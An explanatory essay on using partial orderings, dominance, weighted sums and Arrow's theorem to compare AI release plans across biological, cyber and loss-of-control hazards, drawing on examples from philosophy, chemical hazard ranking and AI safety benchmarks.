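# Partial orderings of risk in AI deployment decisions

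## What is a partial ordering of risks?

A partial ordering of risks ranks options consistently by how dangerous they are, but it does not have to rank every pair. It may leave two options unranked when each is safer in a different respect. The idea comes from order theory, a branch of mathematics, and economists and philosophers have used it for decades to study choices in which values conflict. It is relevant to the release of AI systems because one system can add to several different dangers. It may help users make biological weapons or break into computer networks, and it may act in ways that its developer can no longer control.

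Suppose a developer has a finished model and is considering four release plans, A, B, C and D, and the option of releasing nothing, N. Plan A has tight safeguards against biological misuse and looser ones against cyber misuse. Plan B does the reverse. A committee has to decide this week, but its members have no agreed figure for weighing biological risk against cyber risk.

| Option | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control | Benefit |
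|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| N (no release) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented. The three harm columns run from 0 to 10, and lower is safer; in the last column higher is better.

### What dominance settles

Each column is a criterion on which the committee judges the options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. All four release plans have the same benefit, so only the harm scores matter when comparing them. If hᵢ(X) is the harm score of option X on criterion i, then X dominates Y when hᵢ(X) ≤ hᵢ(Y) for all three criteria and hᵢ(X) < hᵢ(Y) for at least one.

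Plan A dominates C because it has a lower risk of biological misuse (2 against 5) and loss of control (3 against 4), and the same risk of cyber misuse. A also dominates D, which has the same scores except for a higher risk of cyber misuse (7 against 6). Plan B dominates C because it is better on all three harms. Dominance ranks these three of the six pairs, but not the other three. A and D are both better than B on biological misuse but worse on cyber misuse, so neither can be ranked against B. C and D can't be ranked either, because C is one point better on cyber misuse and worse on the other two harms.

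None of these verdicts required anyone to decide whether a 6 for cyber misuse is as bad as a 6 for biological misuse. They do not depend on the spacing of the scores either, so squaring every number in the cyber column would leave all three unchanged. This makes dominance very hard to dispute, but also rather weak. A would not dominate an imaginary plan with scores of 1.9, 10 and 10, because that plan scores a tenth of a point lower on biological harm, though hardly anyone would hesitate to prefer A. Dominance gives the committee part of the ranking without any judgements about weightings, the numbers that set how much a unit of harm on one criterion counts against a unit on another. Such judgements can add more to the ranking.

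A ranking is complete if, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. A partial ordering does not have to be complete, but it must be transitive, which means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Two options are unranked when neither is better and they are not equally good.

Mathematicians draw such a ranking as a Hasse diagram, in which each option is a dot, better options sit higher, and a line joins two dots when one is better and no other option ranks between them. For the release plans, A and B sit on the upper row and C and D on the lower. Lines run down from A to C and D, and from B to C. B sits higher than D, but it does not rank above D because no downward path of lines connects them. Option N sits off to the side with no lines. It is safer than every plan on every hazard but worse than every plan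 on benefit, so it cannot be ranked against any of them by dominance.

Nothing on the diagram lies above A, and nothing lies above B. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls such options maximal: no available option is better. An optimal option has to meet a stricter test and be at least as good as every other available option. In a complete and transitive ranking the two notions coincide, but here they come apart. Among the release plans A and B are both maximal, and neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. If N is available too, it joins them as a third maximal option. (Sen argues that choosing a maximal option can be fully reasonable, a claim that needs its own defence.)

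Some gaps in the ranking don't matter for the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person choosing among five objects who knows she prefers one to all the rest, and so doesn't need to rank the other four. Similarly, the gaps between C and D and between B and D are harmless, because A beats both C and D. The committee can rule out C and D without comparing them, but it still has to choose between A and B and decide whether to release at all.

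### Why unranked does not mean equally good

Recording A and B as a tie would commit a committee to ranking B above plan D, even though no one has argued for that ranking. If A and B were exactly equal in value, anything worse than A would also be worse than B. D is worse than A, so it would have to be worse than B. But D has half of B's biological harm, and dominance does not rank the two.

Philosophers usually make this argument with a small improvement instead of a small loss. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces one version to Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. That seems wrong, which suggests the two careers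 are unranked, since unranked options can stay unranked when one of them improves slightly.

Philosophers disagree about what the argument proves. Some reply that one career is better, or that the two are equal, and the person just doesn't know it. John Broome and others hold that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but says they are "on a par", which is a fourth positive relation. Sen's view is simpler. If x and y are unranked, "x is at least as good as y" and "y is at least as good as x" are both false. Every comparison then has a definite answer, and anyone who insists that one of the two statements must be true needs to give a reason.

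The dispute matters less to the committee than it might seem. On the ignorance reading, A and B could turn out to be equal, but the committee does not know that they are, so it should not draw the conclusions that a tie would justify. Nor should it assume that A and B will stay unranked because dominance does not rank them. After further thought, the members might agree that three points of cyber harm matter more than two points of biological harm.

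### Where the gaps come from

The source that philosophers discuss most is conflict between values. Sen gives the example of a man named Ashraf who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh and kill nobody, and the other would kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf has the facts about what each attack would do, but even after reasoning as far as he can, he may be unable to rank one above the other or call them equally bad. He can easily rank many other pairs. For example, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria.

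Missing evidence produces a different kind of gap. Suppose plan A's cyber score of 6 is a rough guess, and the true score could be anywhere from 3 to 9. At 3, A would match plan B on cyber misuse and loss of control and beat it on biological misuse, so A would dominate B and the choice between them would no longer be hard. At 8 or 9, plan D would dominate A, reversing a verdict that looked secure. Testing the safeguards might show where the true score lies, but further thought about how bad cyberattacks are cannot.

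Because people disagree, a group can end up with only a partial ordering even if each member has a complete one. Suppose one committee member ranks the plans A, B, D, C and another ranks them B, A, D, C. They agree that A and B are each better than D and that D is better than C, but they disagree about the order of A and B. Their shared ordering goes further than dominance, which did not rank B against D or C against D. Sen thinks shared rankings like this are often enough to act on. He supposes that Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would have disagreed about how large a role markets should have in an ideal society, but could still have agreed firmly that slavery had to end.

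Sen distinguishes assertive from tentative incompleteness. Incompleteness is assertive when a person finishes reasoning and concludes that neither option is at least as good as the other. It is tentative when, at the moment of decision, information is still to come or an argument has not been thought through. A conflict between values can be tentative, as when a person is undecided only because the problem is complicated and time is short. Sen also notes that some gaps in information are unbridgeable in practice, since most choices have consequences that lie in the future. The number of people who would try to misuse a model after its release is a plausible example, because much of the evidence would arrive only with the release.

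*Preferences* classifies gaps in a ranking by how they could close. Some have exactly one resolution, typically because a complete ranking already exists and the person has yet to discover it. Others could close in several ways, with nothing to determine in advance which, and some cannot close at all. Before a deadline, this distinction can help a committee judge whether another month of evaluation is likely to settle how a particular pair of risks compares. Waiting makes sense for the first kind of gap if the missing facts are obtainable. When a gap cannot close, gathering more evidence only postpones the same choice.

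The lack of a common unit does not by itself prevent two options from being ranked. Biological harm and cyber harm have no natural shared measure, and people often infer that options which differ on both cannot be compared. Sen calls this worry "over-hyped". Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose the banana without a unit for measuring both. In the table, B is better than C even though the two plans differ on three hazards and nobody has supplied a rate of exchange between those hazards. The word "incommensurable" can confuse people because it originally meant "without a common measure", while Andersson and Hsieh, following much of the recent literature, use it for pairs in which neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Calling such pairs "unranked" avoids the ambiguity.

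### Partial orders in engineering

*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) builds an ordering of this kind into a formal safety model for autonomous vehicles and robots. The model uses risk factors, which are hazards such as degraded brakes or driving too close to the vehicle in front. Each factor is inactive, active or mitigated at any moment. Active is the worst of these phases, and the model does not rank the other two against each other by default. A risk state lists the phase of every factor at one moment. Under the model's "mitigation order", one state is at least as good as another if it is at least as good on every factor.

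This is also dominance, but it compares phases instead of scores. The order does not rank a car that has sound brakes but is too close to the vehicle ahead against a car that is at a proper distance but has degraded brakes. A car with both problems is worse than either. A controller that uses the order can therefore rank backing off above staying close, whatever the condition of the brakes, without a number for how bad a brake fault is. Gleirscher also gives a looser version that ignores a factor when its two phases are unranked, so a hazard that is mitigated in one state and inactive in the other no longer prevents a comparison.

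Ranking every pair of states requires more information, so Gleirscher gives each factor a severity interval, running from its least to its worst expected consequences. The severity of a whole state is the smallest interval that covers the intervals of all its active factors. A state counts as better if its interval is lower, or if it lies inside the other state's interval, because a narrower range carries less uncertainty. This gives a linear order, in which any two states can be compared. But a state with severity from 4 to 5 counts as better than one with severity from 0 to 10, which some people would dispute. And if two active factors threaten two separate objects with the same interval of damage, the state's severity is the same as if only one were active. Gleirscher points out this last defect, and adds that linear orders in general settle decisions by "explicit and, therefore, disputable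 criteria". The later journal version, *RiskStructures* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and Woodcock, 2021), kept all three orders, using the partial ones for qualitative information and the linear one for quantitative.

A parallel line of work on self-driving cars takes a middle course. It began with *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), and Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, has extended it to planning under uncertainty. A rulebook is a set of rules, each with a measure of how badly a given course of action violates it, together with priorities that need not cover every pair of rules. In Wongpiromsarn's example, avoiding pedestrians comes before keeping to the lane, which comes before both the flow of traffic and the comfort of passengers, and those last two have no order between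 them. One course of action is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a rule of higher priority. (Wongpiromsarn calls a course of action "optimal" when no other is strictly better, which in the terms used above makes it maximal.)

The same method works on the release plans. If biological misuse takes priority over the other two hazards, and those two stay unordered relative to each other, all six pairs of plans can be ranked, and the order is A, D, B, C. Plan D now ranks above B because its biological score is 2 and B's is 4, and it would still rank above B if its scores for cyber misuse and loss of control both rose to 10.

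## Does putting every risk on one scale force arbitrary trade-offs?

The obvious way to choose between plans A and B is to turn the three harm scores into one number. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

H(X) = w₁h₁(X) + w₂h₂(X) + w₃h₃(X)

Here h₁, h₂ and h₃ are plan X's scores for biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control, the w's are positive weights, and a lower total means a safer plan. We can leave benefit out of the sum for now because it is the same for all four plans. If every weight is 1, A totals 2 + 6 + 3 = 11 and B totals 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, so B is safer. If biological misuse counts double, A totals 13 and B totals 14, so A is safer.

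| Biological weight (other weights 1) | A | B | C | D | Order, safest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 15 | 12 | B, A, D, C |
| 1.5 | 12 | 12 | 17.5 | 13 | A and B level, D, C |
| 2 | 13 | 14 | 20 | 14 | A, B and D level, C |
| 3 | 15 | 18 | 25 | 16 | A, D, B, C |

Plan A scores two points lower than B on biological harm and three points higher on cyber harm, so A is safer exactly when 2w₁ is greater than 3w₂, meaning the biological weight is more than 1.5 times the cyber weight. The weight on loss of control makes no difference, since both plans score 3 on it. No positive weights can rank C or D above A, or C above B, because dominance already ranks those pairs. The weights decide only the other three pairs, and they do so through compensation, in which a good score on one hazard makes up for a bad score on another at a fixed rate.

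Even if a committee agrees on the weights, it must still decide how to combine the scores. A cautious committee might compare plans by their worst single score instead of their total. With equal weights, that puts C (worst score 6) ahead of D (worst score 7), although D's total is three points lower. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) varied both the method and the weights in a simulated case where a medical institution chooses among ten AI diagnostic tools that differ in accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the tools with five established methods under four sets of weights, each meant to reflect a realistic setting, and then tested how changes in the weights affected the rankings. The methods included the weighted sum and VIKOR, which also takes account of an option's worst shortfall on any one criterion. Each ranking is specific to a method and a set of weights, and a simulation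 cannot determine which set a hospital should adopt.

### Why equal weights are not neutral

A committee that can't agree on weights can't avoid taking sides by making them all equal, because a weight has no meaning apart from the unit it multiplies. Suppose the biosecurity team reports its scores from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. The plans are as dangerous as before, but with equal weights A totals 20 + 6 + 3 = 29 and B totals 40 + 3 + 3 = 46, so A now ranks as the safer plan. The committee could correct for this by dividing the biological weight by ten, but to know that this is the right correction, it has to know how much biological harm one point stands for and how that compares with a point of cyber harm.

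A common remedy is to rescale each criterion so that the best available plan scores 0 and the worst scores 1. With all four plans included, A scores 0 for biological misuse, 0.75 for cyber misuse and 0 for loss of control, while B scores 0.67, 0 and 0. B has the lower total, 0.67 to 0.75, so it ranks as safer. If plan C is removed, B becomes the worst remaining plan on biological misuse and its score there rises to 1. A's total stays at 0.75, so A now ranks as safer. No one would choose C, which is worse than both A and B, but including it changes which of them ranks as safer.

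Equal weights are defensible if the scales' designers have already weighed the risks against each other by making one point represent the same amount of harm on every scale, such as the same number of expected deaths.

The problem is worse with verbal labels, because they convey only an order. Suppose one plan rates "high" on one hazard and "low" on another, while a second plan rates "medium" on both. If low, medium and high are scored as 1, 2 and 3 and the scores are added, the plans tie at 4. With scores of 1, 2 and 5, the first plan comes out as more dangerous, by 6 to 4. With 1, 3 and 4, the second does, by 6 to 5. All three codings preserve the order of the labels, so the labels give no reason to prefer one coding.

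Many organisations combine labels anyway, using risk matrices, which sort hazards into a grid by likelihood and severity and give each cell a rating or colour. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than one in ten. He also showed that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or put risks in the wrong order. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, stresses that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when severe hazards tend to be unlikely and mild ones likely.

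A two-by-two grid can rate one hazard above another that has greater expected harm (likelihood times severity). In this example, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as high. A hazard that is low on both is rated "low", and a hazard that is high on only one is rated "medium". A hazard with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is therefore rated medium, and its expected harm is 0.09. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, but its expected harm is 0.14. If likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 for every hazard on the list, every "medium" hazard has a smaller expected harm than every "low" one. A similar inverse relationship between likelihood and severity is plausible for AI misuse, where a biological attack would be rare and catastrophic, while cyberattacks are frequent and mostly smaller.

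Cox's critique applies to the matrix's crude categories. It is sometimes taken as an argument against reducing risk to a single rating, but Cox could show that the matrix gets the order wrong only by comparing it with a correct order, which came from multiplying likelihood by severity, itself a single scale. If anything, the critique supports using better numbers.

### Ranking harms without numbers

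In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) try to prioritise AI harms using only an ordering of severity. They use 816 expert annotations of incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository. Each annotation links an incident to a category of harm and a group that suffered it. They rank nine groups by how serious it is when harm falls on them, from artists and content creators at the bottom to the general public at the top. This ranking is illustrative, and users can substitute their own. They then draw a curve for each category of harm. The horizontal axis is the cumulative share of the harms, starting with those to the lowest-ranked group, and the height is the group's rank divided by nine. The area under the curve is the category's score. Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harms lowest, at 0.51.

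The area equals the average rank minus one half, divided by nine. A score of 0.85 therefore means that political and economic harms fell, on average, on a group ranked about 8.2 out of nine, and 0.51 corresponds to an average rank of about 5.1. As Vei and colleagues stress, the calculation takes only the order of the groups as input, but averaging the ranks treats every step up the ranking as equally large. For example, if one category's harms all fall on the group ranked fifth, and another's fall half on the group ranked first and half on the group ranked eighth, the average ranks are 5 and 4.5, so the first category gets priority. If harm to the eighth group were 20 times as serious as harm to the first, and harm to the fifth group 5 times as serious, the average seriousness would be 5 and 10.5, and the priority would reverse without any change in the order of the groups.

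The results hold up against small disagreements about how to order the nine groups. When Vei and colleagues swapped up to five randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups, the ranking of harm categories barely changed, with correlations between the rankings of 0.97 or more. But with larger disagreements about the order, the score for political and economic harms can range from 0.13 to 0.86.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

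Perhaps there is a cleverer rule that uses only the order of the plans on each hazard and still produces a complete ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no such rule can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions. Arrow was writing about voters, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, criteria can take the place of people. Each hazard then "votes" by ranking the plans from safest to most dangerous. The conditions become:

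- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the hazards.
- It always produces a complete and transitive ranking.
- If one plan is safer than another on every hazard, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two plans depends only on how the hazards rank those two.
- No single hazard settles every pair on which it favours one plan.

When there are at least three plans and a finite number of hazards, at least two, no rule satisfies all five.

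Ranking plans by which is safer on a majority of hazards can produce a circle. Suppose three plans score (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) on three hazards, where lower is safer. The first plan is safer than the second on two hazards, the second is safer than the third on two, and the third is safer than the first on two, so there is no safest plan. Rescaling from best to worst avoids circles but breaks the fourth condition, since removing C changed the order of A and B. Giving biological misuse priority over everything else breaks the fifth.

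Whether the theorem applies to criteria is disputed. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that it doesn't carry over to moral values, because a value, unlike a voter, can rank any given set of options in only one way. A rule for combining values therefore doesn't need to handle every possible combination of rankings. This is a good objection when the scores are already in. It is weaker for a committee that has to adopt a rule before testing is complete, because the evaluations could still put the plans in many different orders on each hazard. Arrow similarly required a rule to handle every combination because a procedure has to be chosen before anyone knows what the preferences will be. Other versions of the theorem work with a single set of rankings, but they require that whenever two pairs of options show the same pattern of verdicts, the overall verdict is the same too. That is a demanding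 requirement for risks, because it would forbid treating a plan that is slightly worse on cyber misuse differently from one that is disastrously worse.

Proper measurement alone does not solve the problem. Sen extended Arrow's framework to numerical scales in 1970 and found that the impossibility remains if the scales cannot be compared with each other. Knowing that A is two points better than B on one scale and three points worse on another does not help without a way to compare those points. Comparability across criteria makes a complete ranking possible again.

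Rough comparability between hazards is enough. If "high" means the same level of harm for every hazard, a committee can rank each plan by its middle grade, and this rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. In the table, A, B and D have a middle score of 3 and C has a middle score of 5, so C ranks last and the others tie. Comparing plans by their worst scores also becomes meaningful, as does adding scores if the units match. But if the biosecurity and cybersecurity teams have very different thresholds for "high", the grades carry no more information than separate rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's result applies again.

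### Giving up completeness

Arrow's second condition requires every pair of plans to be ranked. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, dropped that requirement but kept transitivity and the other conditions on the rule. In terms of hazards, the result is that there must be a group of hazards with two properties. If one plan does better than another on every hazard in the group, it ranks higher overall, regardless of the hazards outside the group. If one plan does better on one hazard in the group and the other plan does better on another, the pair stays unranked. A plan that does worse than another on any hazard in the group therefore cannot count as at least as good overall.

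A group of one hazard is Arrow's dictator and ranks nearly every pair, while a group of all the hazards includes every hazard's ordering but leaves many pairs unranked. Weymark describes the choice of group size as a trade-off between spreading authority widely and having a ranking that is as complete as possible. He also proves that if the rule must treat all hazards alike and follow dominance wherever it ranks a pair, the only possible rule is dominance itself. So a committee comparing the release plans with only separate orderings, and no grounds for favouring any hazard, can't rank more pairs than the partial ordering it started with unless it gives up one of the other conditions.

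Weymark compares his rule with an older one, studied by Sen, that fills in the gaps by declaring every unranked pair a tie. These ties are not transitive, as the earlier comparison with plan D implies, so they don't mean that the plans are equally good. But the shortlist is A and B under both rules.

### Small improvements and vague comparisons

Arrow and Weymark dealt with a shortage of information. Raz's argument about the lawyer and the clarinettist suggests that some pairs would stay unranked even for someone who could compare harms across hazards. It also conflicts with the weighted sum. Whatever the other weights, the sum makes A and B equal only at a ratio of 1.5, where both total 12 in the table above. If A's cyber score then falls from 6 to 5.9, A becomes the better plan, with a total of 11.9 against 12. But committee members who find A and B hard to compare will probably find them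 just as hard to compare after that change. If they are right, then by Raz's reasoning A and B were not equal before it. If neither plan was better before it either, no single weighting can describe how they compare.

The weak point is the phrase "if they are right". A defender of the single scale can appeal to the ignorance reading and reply that the members just can't detect a difference of a tenth of a point. This reply is hard to refute, but it assumes that biological and cyber harm have an exact exchange rate that careful people keep failing to find, and it's not obvious what would make any one rate correct.

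Chang argues through a series of small steps that options like these are still comparable. Suppose a plan like A, but with a cyber score of 10, is plainly worse than B, and its cyber score then improves a little at a time until it reaches 6. According to Chang, one small improvement on one criterion cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. Chang concludes that A and B are still comparable, and calls the relation between them "on a par". Critics answer that a long enough series of seemingly harmless steps can lead from almost any starting point to almost any conclusion, as in the paradox of the heap.

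Broome uses a similar series to reach a different conclusion. As the cyber score falls from 10 to 3, the plan goes from plainly worse than B to plainly better, with a doubtful zone in between. It is hard to believe that the zone begins at a sharp point, such as 7.42. So near its edge there should be plans that are definitely not safer than B, though it is not definitely false that B is safer than them. Broome holds that this imbalance is enough to make B safer, in which case those plans were never in the zone. So if the zone contained pairs that are definitely unranked, it would need sharp edges. Broome concludes that "safer" is vague throughout the zone. Some philosophers deny that the imbalance makes B safer. They say that showing the other plan is not safer doesn't settle whether B is. Chang objects instead that when it is unclear whether a man is bald, people can stipulate an answer and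 nothing of substance is left to argue about, whereas a choice between two careers still seems to matter after someone has stipulated which is "better".

For a committee choosing weights, these views differ less than they seem to. On Broome's view, each exact weighting is one permissible way of making "safer" precise. Choosing a ratio of 2 is then a bit like setting the age of adulthood at 18. Lawmakers have to pick some number, and 17 or 19 would have worked about as well, but 5 would have been absurd. On Raz's view, an exact ratio fits less well, because using it means calling one plan safer when neither is. On both views, for some plans the reasons don't determine an exact figure, but for many others any reasonable figure gives the same answer.

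### The case for a single scale

The best argument for a single scale is that a decision implies weights even if the committee refuses to set them. If the committee releases A and not B, it accepts three more points of cyber harm to avoid two points of biological harm, so it acts as though the biological weight is at least 1.5 times the cyber weight. If it releases B, it acts as though the ratio is at most 1.5. Releasing nothing also implies a weighting. If the harms are weighted equally, B has 10 points of harm and 5 points of benefit, so by choosing N over B the committee treats a point of benefit as worth at most two points of harm.

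A critic can fairly object that a person who picks between unranked options hasn't revealed a hidden weight, any more than someone who tosses a coin has revealed a preference for heads. But the implied weights can do damage whether or not anybody holds them. Suppose the committee releases A instead of B. A month later, for another model, it turns down a safeguard that would cut biological harm by four points and add two points of cyber harm. The first decision fits only a ratio of 1.5 or more, and the second only a ratio of 0.5 or less. Now reverse both. Releasing B adds two biological points and removes three cyber points, and adopting the safeguard removes four biological points and adds two cyber points. Overall, biological harm falls by two points and cyber harm by one. Assuming that points mean the same for both models and that harms add up across them, the committee has made the world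 worse on both hazards, and nobody needs to know the correct weighting to see it. (Arguments about money pumps, in which a series of choices leaves someone worse off, develop the same worry into a case for completeness.)

There is evidence that governments lose a great deal this way. Tengs et al. (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, collected cost estimates for 587 measures in the United States. The median cost of saving a year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxic substances. Tammy Tengs and John Graham, of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, then examined what else the money could have bought, using the 185 measures for which they had national data. In Tengs's account for the NCPA, a US think tank, those measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000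 years of life. The same sum could have saved about 1,230,000 years of life if it had been spent on the most cost-effective measures, which would mean roughly 60,000 more lives saved each year.

In one of Tengs's examples, screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 a year from emissions control to the newborn program would have added about 192 years of life, with a negligible effect on the workers at the plants.

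In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling disputes the estimate of 60,000 lives. She found that the regulator had never put into force 79 of the 90 environmental measures in the study of 185. Tengs and Graham assumed that at least 59 of those 79 were being carried out to some extent, based on expert estimates that they did not publish. If firms were not spending money on these measures, there was no money to redirect to anything else. This is a serious problem for the estimate, but it does not affect the comparison between two programmes that were running, or the reasoning behind that comparison.

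Heinzerling's other objection matters more for AI risk. Counting life-years leaves out nonfatal injuries and damage to ecosystems. It also involves moral choices, since it gives less weight to saving an old person than a young one and, with discounting, less weight to lives saved in the future. Tengs replied that medical and safety measures have uncounted benefits too. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response*, Heinzerling (2002) agreed but doubted that the omissions balance out, because environmental rules almost always protect ecosystems as well as people, while a helmet law protects only people.

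Both sides of that dispute can agree that the study compares years of life with years of life. It shows what is lost by paying very different prices for the same good. This strongly supports using a common unit where one exists, and developers could do so more than they do, for instance by estimating expected deaths from both biological and cyber misuse. It gives weaker support to a scale that also has to cover loss of privacy, damage to institutions or the loss of human control, because measuring waste there requires first deciding how those harms compare.

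Graham later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. Drawing on that experience, Graham reports in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* that from 2001 to 2006 benefit-cost analysis, which expresses costs and benefits in money, also helped to protect and advance life-saving rules in a business-friendly administration. An official who can put a figure on the deaths a rule would prevent can set it against the rule's cost to industry, whereas a list of unranked concerns might be easier to dismiss.

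### Arbitrary or only disputed?

A weight is arbitrary if nobody can give a reason for choosing it over the alternatives, and disputed but reasoned if people give reasons and still disagree. The charity evaluator GiveWell uses weights of the second kind. It has to compare programmes that save children's lives with programmes that do other kinds of good, so it publishes "moral weights" for the different outcomes and explains how it arrived at them. Many people would choose different numbers, but they can see what they disagree with and work out whether their own numbers would change the recommendation.

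People can give reasons of this kind for weighting AI hazards too. Someone who wants to give biological misuse more weight can point to the number of people an epidemic could kill, or argue that a released pathogen can't be recalled, while a software flaw can often be patched. Someone who wants to give cyberattacks more weight can point to how often they happen. Arrow's theorem shows that a complete ranking has to draw on some comparison between hazards, but it doesn't show that such comparisons are baseless.

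Trade-offs are arbitrary when they rest on equal weights that nobody has justified, or on labels turned into numbers for convenience. If Raz or Broome is right, falsely precise trade-offs are arbitrary too, because reasons about epidemics and patches will hardly ever show that the ratio is 1.6 rather than 1.4.

How much that matters depends on which two plans are being compared. Dominance could not rank the imaginary plan with scores of 1.9, 10 and 10 below A. But if cyber misuse and loss of control have the same weight, that plan is safer than A only if biological misuse has more than 110 times the weight of either. People can disagree widely about the right ratio and still all reject the plan. Between A and B the threshold is 1.5, and careful people could easily choose ratios on either side of it.

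## How much can be decided without fixing the weights?

Dominance uses no weights at all, and it ranks three of the six pairs of release plans in the running example. To see whether that is typical, suppose two systems get independent scores on m hazards, with no ties. On any one hazard the first system has an even chance of being the safer one, so it is safer on all m with probability (1/2)^m. The second system has the same chance, so the probability that one of them dominates the other is

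2 × (1/2)^m = 2^(1 − m)

*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021), a study of optimisation with many goals, derives the probability that one of two options dominates the other when the objectives are independent. If each hazard is an objective, the probability is 25% for three hazards, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. A committee that adds hazards to its list to be thorough should therefore expect dominance to rank fewer pairs of options.

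Real hazards are rarely independent, though. A developer that filters its training data and tests carefully will tend to do better on several hazards at once. Suppose the gap between two systems on each of m hazards is the sum of a shared part, reflecting general care, and a part specific to that hazard, and that all these parts are independent draws from one distribution symmetric about zero. The first system is ahead on every hazard exactly when every specific part exceeds the negative of the shared part. That negative has the same distribution as the specific parts, so the chance that it is the smallest of the m + 1 values is 1/(m + 1). The same holds for the second system, so the chance that one system dominates the other is 2/(m + 1), or 50% for three hazards, 33% for five and 18% for ten.

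Correlation can also be negative. If biological and cyber safeguards compete for the same engineers, a plan that does well on one will tend to do badly on the other, as A and B do. The chance of dominance then falls below 2^(1 − m).

### Dominance in real hazard data

Environmental chemists have used partial orderings since the 1980s, because a chemical that lingers for years may be only mildly toxic, while a very toxic one may soon break down. Halfon and Reggiani (1986), in *On ranking chemicals for environmental hazard*, compared 34 organic chemicals on seven criteria related to how they accumulate in living things and degrade. The ranking had only four levels, so at least nine chemicals shared a level. Four chemicals were at the top, but with five criteria instead of seven, hexachlorobenzene alone ranked as the most hazardous. Dropping a criterion makes a ranking more decisive by removing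 one possible reason to leave a pair unranked, but it amounts to giving that criterion a weight of zero.

The ranked pairs can be counted in later studies of this kind. *Partial Order and Inclusion of Stakeholder's Knowledge* (Bruggemann and Carlsen, 2018) compares 12 obsolete pesticides on persistence, accumulation in living things and toxicity. *Order–Theoretical Tools to Support Risk Assessment of Chemicals* (De Loof, Rademaker and colleagues, 2012) compares 17 pesticides heavily used in Italy on four criteria for how likely they are to reach groundwater.

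Similar counts are possible for AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published the scores of eight models in four risk categories of a Stanford benchmark, HELM AIR, and of six models on the five tests of another Stanford benchmark, HELM Safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives nine AI companies letter grades for their practices, not for hazards, in six domains such as risk assessment and governance.

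| Options compared | Criteria | Pairs ranked by dominance | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pesticides (Bruggemann and Carlsen) | 3 | 35 of 66 (53%) | 25% |
| 17 pesticides (De Loof and colleagues) | 4 | 40 of 136 (29%) | 12.5% |
| 8 AI models, HELM AIR | 4 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 12.5% |
| 6 AI models, HELM Safety | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) | 6% |
| 9 AI companies, AI Safety Index | 6 | 31 of 36 (86%) | 3% |

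Every share is well above what it would be under independence. The 86% for companies is partly due to the coarse grades, which turn small differences into ties, and ties don't prevent dominance. The 82% for models probably reflects large differences in how careful developers are overall. On HELM AIR, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each dominate all six other models, but neither dominates the other, so someone looking for the safest model would still have two candidates. A committee comparing its own release plans should expect a share lower than 82%, since its plans differ mainly in where they put the safeguards.

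Many pairs are unranked because of a tiny difference. Aldrin scores far worse than DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, on persistence (0.264 against 0.009) and toxicity (0.627 against 0.160), but dominance doesn't rank it as more hazardous because DDE scores slightly worse on accumulation (0.856 against 0.852). On HELM Safety, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.92 and Grok-4 scores 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests. The pair is unranked because Grok-4 leads by 0.97 to 0.96 on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

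De Loof and colleagues tried to complete their ranking of 17 pesticides without weights. They ordered the pesticides by average position across all the complete rankings consistent with the partial one, of which there are about 639 billion. Like rescaling from best to worst, this method lets an option that no one would choose affect the order of the others. Five complete rankings of the release plans are consistent with dominance. Plan A's average position across them is 1.4 and plan B's is 1.8, so A comes first. Without plan D, only two complete rankings remain, and A and B tie.

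### How AILuminate turns twelve hazards into one grade

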